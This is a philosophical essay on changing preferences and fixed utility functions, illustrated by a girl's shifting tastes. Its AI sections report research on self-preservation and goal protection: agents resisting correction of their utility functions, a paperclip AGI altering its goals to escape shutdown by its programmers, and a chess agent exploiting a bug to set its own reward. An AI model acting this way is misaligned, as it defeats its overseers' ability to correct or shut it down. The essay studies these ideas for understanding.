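The taxi driver and the Wyoming teacher at least have known preferences. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considered choices in which people don't know what they will prefer afterwards or what their new life will be like. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* explains her distinction between two kinds of transformative experience. An epistemically transformative experience teaches someone something she could learn only by having an experience of that type, such as what the yeast spread Vegemite tastes like to her. A personally transformative experience changes someone's values, and therefore her utility function. Becoming a parent can do both.

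According to the essay, not knowing how Vegemite tastes is no special problem for decision theory. Someone who has never eaten it can assign probabilities to how much she will like it, even if she can't imagine the flavour. If she thinks her utility for it is equally likely to be −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30, trying it has an expected utility of −18, so she should refuse if refusing has a utility of 0. The probabilities may be hard to settle, but her friends' reports and their expressions as they eat it can help.

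Paul doubted that other people's reports or scientific surveys could tell someone how she in particular would find parenthood. Mathony and Messerli later tested part of this worry by looking at studies of how well people predict their own happiness. They found that people mispredict their happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for ordinary ones. If they measured the problem correctly, people's ignorance about parenthood is the same kind they have about ordinary experiences.

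When an experience changes what people value, knowing more doesn't remove the conflict between their present and future preferences. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He now prefers a child-free life with time for his friends and for volunteering, but he knows that if he adopted, he would love the child so much that he would prefer being a parent. Under standard decision theory, he should choose using his present utility function, although he would have a different one while living as a parent.

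He will be glad if he adopts, but that may not be a reason to adopt. Pettigrew, following Elizabeth Harman, gives a case in which the same reasoning clearly fails. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will come to love that child and be glad she didn't wait. But if she waits, she will presumably love the other child and be glad she waited. Her later gladness can't be a reason for either choice if she would feel it either way.

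Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people (steer their choices without removing any options) if those people would afterwards judge themselves better off. A nudge towards adoption could pass this test by giving people the preferences that make them approve of it. Pettigrew thinks such a nudge would still be illegitimate.

Paul advised people to ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. They can answer this without predicting how much they would enjoy the result. But the wish to discover a new self is itself a present desire, and it may change along with the others. It doesn't provide a utility function that the person has both before and after the experience.

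Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers whether some constant preference explains such changes. Someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure at both ages. It is harder to find a constant preference that would lead a prospective parent to prefer a child-free life before adopting and parenthood afterwards. The prospective parent could instead ask which preferences he would prefer to have. But he may prefer to keep his child-free preferences before he adopts, and prefer his new ones once he is a parent.

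Being born is not a transformative choice for the person born, because Paul's problem requires someone who already has preferences and may acquire different ones. Mara had no preferences before she was born. Having her may have been a transformative choice for her parents.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew treated a person as a series of selves, each with its own utility function. He proposed that the self making a choice should use a weighted sum of the utilities of the past, present and future selves.

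Suppose that at nine Mara has to pick either a chess club or a dancing class, and that her choice will last until she is fifteen. Her tastes will change in the same way whichever she picks. If w is the weight on her nine-year-old self, the two options are worth

- chess: 3w + 3(1 − w) = 3
- dancing: 1w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 3w

With equal weights, chess scores 3 and dancing scores 2.5, so she should choose chess. Dancing scores higher if the nine-year-old's weight is below one third.

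But multiplying the fifteen-year-old's figures by 3 doesn't change her ranking, including her ranking of gambles. Chess is then worth 9 to her at fifteen, and dancing 12.

| Weight on Mara at nine | Chess | Dancing | Chess, later scale tripled | Dancing, later scale tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 3.25 | 7.5 | 9.25 |

At equal weights, dancing now wins 6.5 to 6. These totals are twice what the original figures give when the nine-year-old has a quarter of the weight. So even if we knew how Mara would choose in every such case, we couldn't tell whether she gives her later self three times the weight or thinks her later self cares three times as much.

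Something besides Mara's preferences at each age has to set the scale. We might assume, for example, that an hour of toothache is equally bad for her at nine and at fifteen. If avoiding it is worth 6 on the nine-year-old's scale and 2 on the fifteen-year-old's, we should triple the later figures. The assumption seems reasonable, and we could support it with what we know about nerves and pain, but not by asking Mara at each age what she would give up to avoid the toothache, because her answers would use the scale we are trying to set.

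The zero point doesn't matter in this example, since adding 10 to all the nine-year-old's figures raises chess and dancing equally. But it does matter when the choice determines which later self will exist. The prospective parent compares a future self who has a child with a different future self who has none, and adding 10 to only one self's utilities could reverse the result.

Some philosophers object to counting future preferences at all. Duncan Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, imagined that he now wants to spend all his money on films, but at fifty will wish he had bought a house. He argued that choosing by both preferences would mean choosing as if he preferred films to the house and the house to films, and nobody can maximize on preferences like that. Pettigrew's method avoids this contradiction because averaging the utilities produces one ranking.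 Macintosh also asked why it should matter to him now that he will later get something he doesn't now care about, and Pettigrew's method does less to answer that. Pettigrew compares a person's selves to artisans who each make one part of an elaborate clock, but this comparison will persuade only someone who already cares about their life as a whole.

A weighted sum may also fail to stay fixed. Pettigrew leaves open whether the self who is choosing should count for more than the others. Suppose Mara always gives three quarters of the weight to the self who is choosing. On the original scale, chess beats dancing by 3 to 1.75 when she is nine, and dancing beats chess by 3.25 to 3 when she is fifteen, so her combined ranking reverses along with her tastes. She could prevent this by using the same weights at every age, as Bricker does by treating all moments equally, but at nine and at fifteen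 she may disagree about what those weights should be. Averaging her opinions about the weights would also require weights.

Whatever the weights, they can't extend the sum to the time before Mara's birth. There was no self then whose utilities they could multiply.

### Dietrich and List's fixed ranking of reasons

In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed that people rank options by the options' properties, and that different properties motivate a person at different times. Part of their model stays fixed through these changes, and it doesn't require comparing the strength of a person's desires at different times.

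- Each option has certain properties. Chess offers a mental challenge, for example, and dancing offers music and the company of friends.
- At any time, some set M of properties motivates the agent. Dietrich and List call M her motivational state.
- The agent has one ranking of bundles of properties, which stays the same when M changes.

To find her preference between two options, we list the properties of each that belong to M and see which bundle ranks higher. Suppose Mara ranks music with company first, then challenge, then music alone, and an empty bundle last. At nine, only challenge and music motivate her, so chess counts as challenge and dancing counts as music alone. She therefore prefers chess. At fifteen, company motivates her as well, so dancing counts as music with company, and she prefers it to chess. The waiting room has none of these properties and comes last at both ages.

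Dietrich and List derived the fixed ranking from two axioms.

- If two options have the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If more properties begin to motivate her, but neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those two options stays the same.

They proved that, given a technical condition about which motivational states are possible, an agent's preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when a single ranking of bundles generates her preferences in every state. For instance, if Mara began to care about being outdoors, that change couldn't alter her preference between chess and dancing when both take place indoors.

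A defender of fixed utility can test this account of Mara. If it is right and her friends leave the class when she is fifteen, she should go back to chess, because dancing would then offer only music. If she keeps dancing alone and still prefers it to chess, either some other property motivates her or her ranking of bundles has changed. A defender who names a new property every time a test fails has the same problem as one who keeps inventing new kinds of skill for Stigler and Becker's model.

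The fixed ranking also excludes changes that seem possible. Suppose Mara dislikes competition, and her ranking places every bundle that includes it below the empty bundle. However much attention she pays to competition, she will never prefer a competitive activity to the waiting room. For her to become someone who loves to compete, her ranking itself would have to change, and Dietrich and List don't explain how that could happen. It is hard to see what principle of rationality would forbid such a change. A defender could split the property into "competition that frightens her" and "competition that thrills her" and rank them separately, but Dietrich and List had themselves criticized this kind of ever finer description.

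The model also does not specify how Mara should plan for a change she foresees. At nine, she may know that the company of friends will motivate her at fifteen. That knowledge affects her choice then only if "I will like this later" is already one of the properties that motivate her at nine.

The model cannot use an empty motivational state to describe Mara before her birth. By the first axiom, an agent in that state is indifferent between all options, and somebody has to exist to be indifferent. The same problem arises with a constant utility function. Even if every human being shares one ranking of bundles, that ranking was not Mara's before she was born, and neither was Becker's extended function.

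### Utility at a single moment

Richard Jeffrey's theory of decision needs no ranking that outlasts the moment. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he let people rank propositions, and on a common reading of his theory a proposition's desirability is how welcome the news of its truth would be. The desirability of A is the average of the ways in which A could be true, weighted by how likely each is given A:

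des(A) = P(B | A) · des(A and B) + P(not B | A) · des(A and not B).

At fifteen, Mara thinks there is a three-in-four chance that her friends will be in the dancing class. The class is worth 5 to her with them and 1 without them, so the news that she has a place is worth ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4. The probabilities and desirabilities describe her as she is now. The formula applies even if her basic desires were different at nine or will be different next year.

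In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden turned this indifference to a person's history into a general view of rationality, which he called time-slice rationality. A time-slice is an agent at one moment. Hedden held that what it is rational for an agent to believe, want or do at a given moment depends only on her mental states at that moment. He also held that she should treat her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times the same way she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, Mara at nine may take account of her later love of dancing only as she might take account of her brother's.

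Part of the appeal comes from imagined cases in which it is unclear which later person is the same as the earlier one, such as when a machine makes two copies of somebody. Hedden thought it would be odd if people had to settle that question before they could know what to believe or do.

Critics object that the view gives no grounds for criticizing a self-defeating series of choices. Pettigrew gives a case like that of Hammond's potential addict, except that the new taste wears off. At 1pm a man would like to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather not log on at all than stay for half an hour. Once he has logged on, he will want to stay for the half hour. If he does what he most wants at each moment, he ends up with the outcome he liked least at 1pm and likes least again at 1:31.

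Hedden replied that the requirements of rationality apply to what an agent can do at a given time. At 1pm the man can choose whether to log on, but he can't at that point ensure that he'll log off at 1:05, so "log on for five minutes" isn't one of his options. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each do better by confessing but would both be better off if neither did, so two people can each choose rationally and still produce a result they both dislike. Hedden thought that one person's rational choices at two different times could conflict in the same way.

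A time-slice theorist can still criticize the man for logging on if he knew at 1pm that he would stay on. In that case, he should have stayed off, like Strotz's sophisticated consumer, or precommitted by installing an app that logs him off after five minutes.

Many people will feel that he ought to be able to log off without the app. Some philosophers agree, and say that he should choose the best plan at 1pm and stick to it. Pettigrew points out that once a plan for the agent's whole life is available, this rule would commit him to it for good, and he asks why "the dead hand of the past" should bind him. A plan that Mara made at nine could keep her playing chess at fifty. The reply to the critics is therefore convincing for Mara, who has no reason to let her nine-year-old self decide everything, but less convincing for the man on social media, whose preferences change only for half an hour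 and then return to what they were. A time-slice theorist has to treat his regret at 1:31 as something like another person's complaint, which is not how regret usually feels.

An agent who chooses only by her present utility function can have a reason to replace it with another. Macintosh imagines that you have no marbles and want as many of his as possible. He is tired of guarding them, so he offers you five if you come to want exactly five. By your present preference, you should accept and stop wanting more, because otherwise you will get none. Macintosh thinks you should accept even if you must come to hate marbles, although you will then be unhappy to receive them.

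On a time-slice view, Mara had no utility function before she was born, because no time-slice of her existed yet. This is not a problem for Hedden or for a follower of Jeffrey, since neither requires the utility function she has at one time to be hers at any other time.

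## 2008 to 2026: the claim that agents come to have fixed goals

A defender of fixed utility can agree that Mara had no utility function before she was born and that her tastes drifted for years afterwards, but still claim that agents tend to end up with fixed goals. If they do, questions about how those goals began do little to weaken the defender's position. Most of the people who argue this way study artificial intelligence, because a machine may one day be able to rewrite its own goals or stop anyone else from rewriting them, whereas a nine-year-old girl has much less control over what she will like at fifteen.

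### Why an agent would protect its utility function

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently capable AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He explained his reasoning in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He began with an agent whose circular preferences others can exploit, as the dealer exploited the stamp collector. Economic competition and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting, but a machine that could examine and improve itself would look for all its weaknesses. Removing them would leave it with preferences that a utility function can represent.

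An agent with a utility function has a reason to keep it, because the agent judges any proposed change by its current function, and a future self that pursued something else would usually do badly by that standard. In Omohundro's example, a malicious arsonist could give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would consider a future full of burnt books terrible, so it should guard against the arsonist's influence.

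Only the argument about protection is about whether an agent's goals stay fixed over time. An agent could remove every circular preference and still, like Mara, rank things differently six years later.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, which arise because the agent physically stores its utility function. An agent might care about the form of the stored function. It might delete parts of the function to save memory. Or it might add a preference for revenge and show the new function to a rival to deter an attack.

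### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not modify its utility function if it changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues sought a result that would hold even if the agent broke ties arbitrarily. In their model, an agent at each step t chooses an ordinary action and the utility function, u(t+1), that it will have at the next step. Each utility function assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds these numbers over all future steps, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.

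They compared three ways of doing the sum.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores every step by its present function, u(t), and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A realistic agent also scores every step by u(t), but it takes into account that a changed self will choose differently.

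Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. They proved that using such a command is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because it then gets 1 at every step. Its total is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and no agent in the model can get more. An ignorant agent has no reason to use the command or to avoid it, so it may ruin its ability to play chess by accident. A realistic agent foresees that its future self would stop trying to win if its utility were always 1, so it doesn't use the command. More generally, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only modify itself in ways that keep its actions equally good by its original utility function.

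Suppose someone offers nine-year-old Mara a pill that will immediately give her the tastes she would otherwise have at fifteen. She has a free hour this afternoon.

| Mara's way of deciding | Value with the pill | Value without it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 4 (dancing, by her tastes at fifteen) | 3 (chess, by her tastes at nine) | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 3 (she expects to play chess anyway) | 3 (chess) | Indifferent |
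| Realistic | 1 (dancing, by her tastes at nine) | 3 (chess) | Refuses |

The hedonistic comparison uses figures from two utility functions, so its result depends on how we scale one relative to the other. If we divide the later figures by 4, which leaves her preferences at fifteen unchanged, the pill is worth 1 to the hedonistic Mara and she refuses it. The realistic Mara refuses on any scale, because she uses only one function. Everitt and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting every function to values between 0 and 1 and treating those values as comparable.

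They called it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well according to its first utility function, since that is the function it maximizes. They also pointed out that this can be a drawback, because if designers give an agent the wrong function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist.

The realistic Mara refuses the pill only if she wants the chess hour regardless of what she will enjoy. If she already wants whichever activity she will enjoy more, she may accept the pill without changing what she ultimately wants. (Some defenders generalize this by saying that a person's utility function includes the process by which it changes.) The argument that agents protect their goals therefore needs an assumption about what an agent's present preferences imply for later times.

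For an agent that meets this assumption, the argument suggests that a fixed function begins when the agent becomes able to protect whatever goals it has. If Mara had acquired that power at nine, she would have gone on preferring chess, and if at fifteen, dancing. This gives a definite date, but it doesn't make the preferences she had on that date any more hers than the others. In fact she never had that power, because a child can't refuse to grow up.

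### Alice and the werewolf

In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that all this explains only how an agent keeps a fixed goal, not how it came to have one. The same is true of the formal model, which gives the agent a utility function at step 1.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that goals probably start out unstable and that some further process makes them more stable. The agent might rewrite itself, or training or evolution might favour steadier goals because a system that keeps pursuing the same goal has more influence over the future. He also argued that an agent doesn't need a stable goal in order to want one. Its time-slices will tend to agree that stability is best but disagree about whose goal should be made permanent.

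Bensinger's example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then has very different goals. Once human Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or brainwash her other self. Or the two could agree to become a single new agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Both might prefer this to a struggle in which each keeps undoing what the other does.

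The example depends on both Alices coming back repeatedly. If Mara's tastes alternated every month and she paid ten cents each time to exchange a chess ticket for a dancing ticket or the reverse, she would lose $1.20 a year, and both of her selves could gain from a lasting agreement. But Mara's tastes changed only once. By fifteen, she gains nothing by keeping a bargain with her nine-year-old self, who can no longer harm her. Unless the younger Mara can bind the older one, tastes that keep moving in one direction may never settle.

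The werewolf example also shows that the process need not preserve anyone's original goal. If human Alice wins, her goal survives, but if she and the werewolf compromise, the resulting utility function is new. Both outcomes are consistent with the prediction that agents will end up with fixed goals, but neither supports the claim that one function described Alice all along.

In answer, nostalgebraist raised the danger of over-optimising a single measure. A measure that is a good guide in familiar conditions can become a bad one when an agent maximises it. At nine, Mara prefers an hour of chess to an hour of dancing, in a week that also contains school, friends and sleep. If she turned that preference into a permanent goal of playing as many hours of chess as possible, she might give up things she had never thought to include in it. An agent has a chance to notice such a mistake while it can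 still revise its goals, but it will defend the mistake once it has made those goals permanent.

A defender can reply that Mara's mistake was choosing a crude function, and that a better one would value each further hour of chess less and would include friends and sleep. That is fair, but it assumes she could write down a good enough function before making it permanent. The more she doubts this, the more reason she has, even by her present standards, to leave her goals open to change. So it is far from clear that greater intelligence alone would lead an agent to fix its goals early.

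### Changing one's goals on purpose

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, developed Omohundro's exception about threats into a broader argument. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can.) They gave three conditions that probably account for most cases in which an AGI would want a different utility function.

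- It expects to do better, by its old function, if it changes.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its function.

Miller and colleagues describe a case in which an agent benefits from changing its utility function and could not get the same benefit by changing only its behaviour. A villain holds a gun to your head and has a scanner that can read your utility function. Unless you change the function, he will shoot you and then destroy everything you value. Acting differently won't stop him, because he will look at the scan.

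In their story, a machine that wants only paperclips learns that its programmers are frightened and may turn it off. It could promise to care about them, but they would know it would break the promise once it was safe. So it actually changes its goals, giving equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unchanged machine has a one-in-ten chance of surviving to make 1,000 paperclips, while the changed machine has a nine-in-ten chance of surviving to make 500. By the original utility function, changing is worth an expected 450 paperclips, compared with 100 for staying the same.

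This is consistent with the result about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assumed that the environment's responses do not depend on the agent's changes to itself. The villain and the programmers both break that assumption. The result therefore applies best to an agent whose goals others either cannot see or are too weak to act on. Miller and colleagues similarly thought that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to change its utility function. They thought that each of many equal and fiercely competitive machines, however, might give up almost all of its original function for one suited to survival.

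After the change, the machine in the story protects its new goals. It searches itself for any hidden mechanism that would turn it back into a paperclip maximizer, and briefly considers destroying itself to prevent that. It protects its current utility function at every stage, but the function still changes more than once.

### How consistent are language models' preferences?

The arguments so far concern imagined machines, but since 2025 researchers have measured the preferences of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, and presented each pair in both orders to account for a tendency to pick the first option.

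The models didn't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers gave each outcome a range of utilities with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Mara's average utilities were 3 for chess and 1 for dancing, each with a variance of 2, she would choose chess with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time.

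Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. Asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested something close to Omohundro's prediction. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare those futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. But the models were answering questions about hypothetical futures, and the researchers said these answers did not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

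All of these results show that a model's answers to many questions are consistent with each other at one time, as Mara's were at nine, but not whether the model would give the same answers a year later.

Critics have doubted that models' preferences are even consistent. Mazeika and colleagues had inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the ranking of countries did not replicate when they let a model answer that it was indifferent. They also varied the format of survey questions they gave to five models, for example by reversing the order of the answers. These trivial changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the populations of different countries.

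Forced choices can hide a lack of preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models that were allowed to answer "equal preference" or "depends". When stating their preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48.2 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An agent that considers two things equal still has a complete ranking, but one that answers "depends" may have no ranking of them as described.

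Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, pointed out that a researcher can fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers without learning much about new cases. If Mara prefers chess to dancing, she should normally prefer a better game of chess to dancing too. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. For each model, this gave 3,000 sequences of seven choice rates. A sequence passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

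| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven rates makes a sequence fail. Still, the largest of the three models did worse than the middle one, with or without time to reason, which counts against a simple link between model size and coherence.

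A model that chooses consistently may not act on its preferences in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that the best piece would bring about some outcome. Pieces written for an outcome the model ranked high beat pieces written for one it ranked low only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. If a preference is a disposition to choose, the models may still have preferences, but these seem to affect their behaviour less than a person's would.

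Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to Samuelson's idea of revealed preference by requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions and chose which question in each pair to answer. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. Circular preferences were rarer in more capable models. This supports Mazeika and colleagues with new material and real choices, though again only at one time.

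Economists' tests give similarly mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices were highly transitive but less steady when economically irrelevant features changed. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), newer models made more stable choices about risk across different presentations of the same problem. One suggested explanation is that they calculate expected values, in which case the stability may come from the arithmetic rather than a lasting attitude to risk.

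### Do language models' preferences last?

Fewer studies follow preferences over time, and most of those compare different versions of a model. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how much the values that models express changed during post-training, when developers adjust a model already trained on a large body of text. They found that different training methods produced different values even from the same preference data. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive Qwen models on ten kinds of value and found that the scores of later and larger models clustered more tightly. This fits the idea that values settle as systems develop, but each model in the series is a new product, not an older model that has matured.

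*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes several comparisons of language models tested at different times. In one, researchers found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A single version disagreed with itself on repeated questions only 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time. In another, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used the same model name both times, but the provider can change which version a name refers to, so they may have tested two different systems.

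None of these studies tests the claim that agents come to protect their goals. A released model's dispositions stay the same as long as nobody alters its stored parameters, and when developers retrain it, the change is their decision. A test would need a system that could alter its own preferences, understood what the alteration would do, and had repeated opportunities to make it.

### A function that is good enough for now

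A more modest defence is that a fixed utility function approximately describes an agent for a limited period. This does not require predicting what goals the agent will eventually have.

Suppose the value Mara puts on an hour of dancing rises by 0.5 a year, from 1 at age nine to 4 at fifteen, while chess stays at 3 and the waiting room at 0. Her function at nine ranks the three options correctly until she is thirteen, when chess and dancing are equal. After that, it puts those two in the wrong order. Someone who kept using it would make only small errors at first. By her values at those ages, choosing chess for her would give her half a unit less per hour than dancing at fourteen, and one unit less at fifteen.

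The approximation fails sooner for gambles. At nine, Mara prefers a 40 per cent chance of chess and a 60 per cent chance of the waiting room to a certain hour of dancing, because the gamble has an expected value of 1.2 and dancing has a value of 1. The value of dancing passes 1.2 in less than five months. From then on the old function gets this choice wrong, though it will rank chess and dancing correctly for another three and a half years. How long a fixed function stays accurate enough therefore depends on which choices it has to predict and how much error its user can tolerate.

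Akira Pyinya, who writes online about agency, describes the rational agent as a quasistatic approximation, a term from physics. When a piston compresses a gas slowly enough, the gas stays close to equilibrium, so a physicist can use the equations for a gas in equilibrium at each moment even though its state is changing. If the piston slams down, those equations don't describe the gas until it settles. Similarly, we can treat Mara's utility function as constant if her tastes change little in the time she takes to carry out a decision. The value she places on dancing rises by about 0.003 over a weekend, which hardly matters, but by 3 over a six-year club membership, which is as much as chess is worth to her.

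Most economists who study a week's shopping or a year's saving probably use a fixed utility function to approximate one that changes slowly. This doesn't justify using the same function for a whole life, or across a sudden change such as the pill, Alice's full moon or becoming a parent. The approximation also works poorly for early childhood, if tastes form quickly then, and before birth there is no slowly changing function to approximate.

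## Since 2009: one function for a whole life, and whether it says anything

Some defenders of a fixed utility function claim that one exact function describes Mara's whole life, and that anyone who thinks it changed has mistaken part of the function for the whole. This is a stronger claim than saying that a fixed function is a good approximation for a weekend, which implies that the real one changes.

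nostalgebraist's *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022) drew a reply of this sort on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Its example was a nine-year-old boy who doesn't care whether girls like him, though he will probably care a good deal by the time he is fourteen. The defender defined the boy's utility function as his present preferences, conscious and unconscious, plus the process that will change them. On this definition, what the boy thinks of as his goals are only subgoals. They come and go as the process runs, and the function stays the same.

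The defender argued partly from convenience. Anyone who models a changing utility function has to add rules for how it changes, and those rules may as well count as part of the function. He also argued from physics. If deterministic laws govern the boy's body, the "seed" of everything he will ever do already exists when he is born. The defender first placed this seed inside the newborn, then corrected himself. A cosmic ray might hit the boy's brain when he is seven and cause him to grow up attracted to boys instead of girls. At his birth that ray would still be nearly seven light years away, so the seed has to include it.

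The correction does more damage than the defender allowed. If the laws are deterministic, the state of the world a thousand years before the boy's birth determines his choices just as well as its state on the day he was born. The seed was already there, in a world that didn't contain him. In the same sense there was a seed of every leaf on every oak tree, and oak trees have no utility functions. The seed is a cause of the boy's preferences, and as Broome argued, a cause of preference need not be an object of preference. (If some physical events happen by chance, as many physicists believe, there may be no complete seed at all.)

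### Discovering a taste or acquiring one

In a later LessWrong thread, a defender of the fixed utility function suspected that it never makes sense to model a utility function as changing. On his view, people who seem to acquire new wants are learning details of a function they had all along. He also thought a changing function would violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though he admitted he hadn't proved it.

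He is right in the trivial sense that a utility function, like x², is a mathematical object and doesn't change. But if Mara's preferences change, a different function describes her afterwards, just as a different number describes her height after she grows. The axioms don't rule this out, because they don't refer to time.

The claim about learning is more interesting, since people do sometimes find out what they like. One reply was that a baby is becoming who it will be as its mind develops, rather than discovering who it already is. Suppose a student tosses a coin to choose between two colleges. At one he would fall in love with Anna, and at the other with Beth. Either way, he will later strongly prefer the woman he met. Nothing about him at the time of the toss ranks Anna above Beth, so he has no such preference to discover. A defender of a fixed utility function can still write one over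 whole histories that gives both marriages the same high number, but it fits his life because the process of falling in love was written into it.

Another objection was that utility functions suit only "small worlds", where someone can list all the actions and outcomes and rank them. Mara can do this for chess, dancing and the waiting room, but not for a whole life, because completeness would require her to rank every pair of possible histories, including ones full of activities nobody has invented yet.

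In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), Kaj Sotala conceded that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but doubted that it would be the most useful or least misleading model. He suggested looking at decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves between possible consequences while she decides. In his example, option A gives 200 units of utility in one event and −200 in another, while option B gives −500 and 500 in the same two events. She leans towards A while thinking mostly about the first event and towards B while thinking mostly about the second.

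This helps a defender of fixed utility somewhat, since a person's leaning can reverse without any change in the four payoffs. But it explains hesitation over minutes better than a change of taste over six years. Sotala pointed out that the theory, at least in its 1993 version, assumes constant payoffs, which he thought was false of people. One commenter answered that economists predict a good deal about prices and shortages from very simple utility functions. That is true, and it supports using simple functions for small problems.

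### A description from outside time

The thread also contained a more ambitious version of the defence, in which a utility function describes a person's life and behaviour as an all-knowing observer outside time would see them. The observer could also simulate the person in infinitely many situations that never arise. Any function a human could write down would be a crude approximation, and the full one might be too long to write out within the observable universe.

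This gives the most direct answer to the question about birth. A function over complete histories has no date. Asking what Mara's function was in the year before she was born is like asking what the plot of a novel was on page one. Events on page one are part of the plot, but the plot as a whole isn't on any single page. The defender can therefore agree that Mara didn't exist before her birth and deny that this matters.

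But the answer works only because the function is an observer's description of Mara's history, not something she has. An observer could describe the whole course of a river in the same way, and nobody would conclude that the river had preferences. For the description to be a *utility* function, Mara has to act to get the histories with the highest expected numbers, which sounds like a claim about her that could be false.

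### Any policy maximizes some function

It can't be false if the defender may choose any function over histories he likes. Let a history be the full record of what an agent observes and does. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible record so far. Now define a utility function over histories h:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π gives at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

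1. Since U is always 1 or 0, its expected value under any policy is the probability that the history will follow π.
2. No probability is greater than 1.
3. An agent that uses π follows π whatever the world does in response, so for that agent the probability is 1.
4. Therefore π maximizes the expected value of U.

The proof uses no facts about π. It works for a saint, a drunk and a thermostat.

Suppose Mara always takes chess tickets until her thirteenth birthday and dancing tickets from then on. On the day she is born, someone sets a timer to press the chess button on a ticket machine for thirteen years and the dancing button after that. The function that gives 1 to "chess tickets until that date, then dancing tickets" and 0 to everything else describes both Mara and the machine perfectly. If Mara had switched from dancing to chess, or had changed her mind every Tuesday, another function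 would have described her just as well.

The same function also misses some of Mara's preferences, even though it fits everything she does. At thirty she may wish that her grandmother had emigrated sooner. Her grandmother's journey isn't one of Mara's actions, so U gives the same number to a history in which the grandmother left early and one in which she left late, as long as Mara's own choices follow the policy in both.

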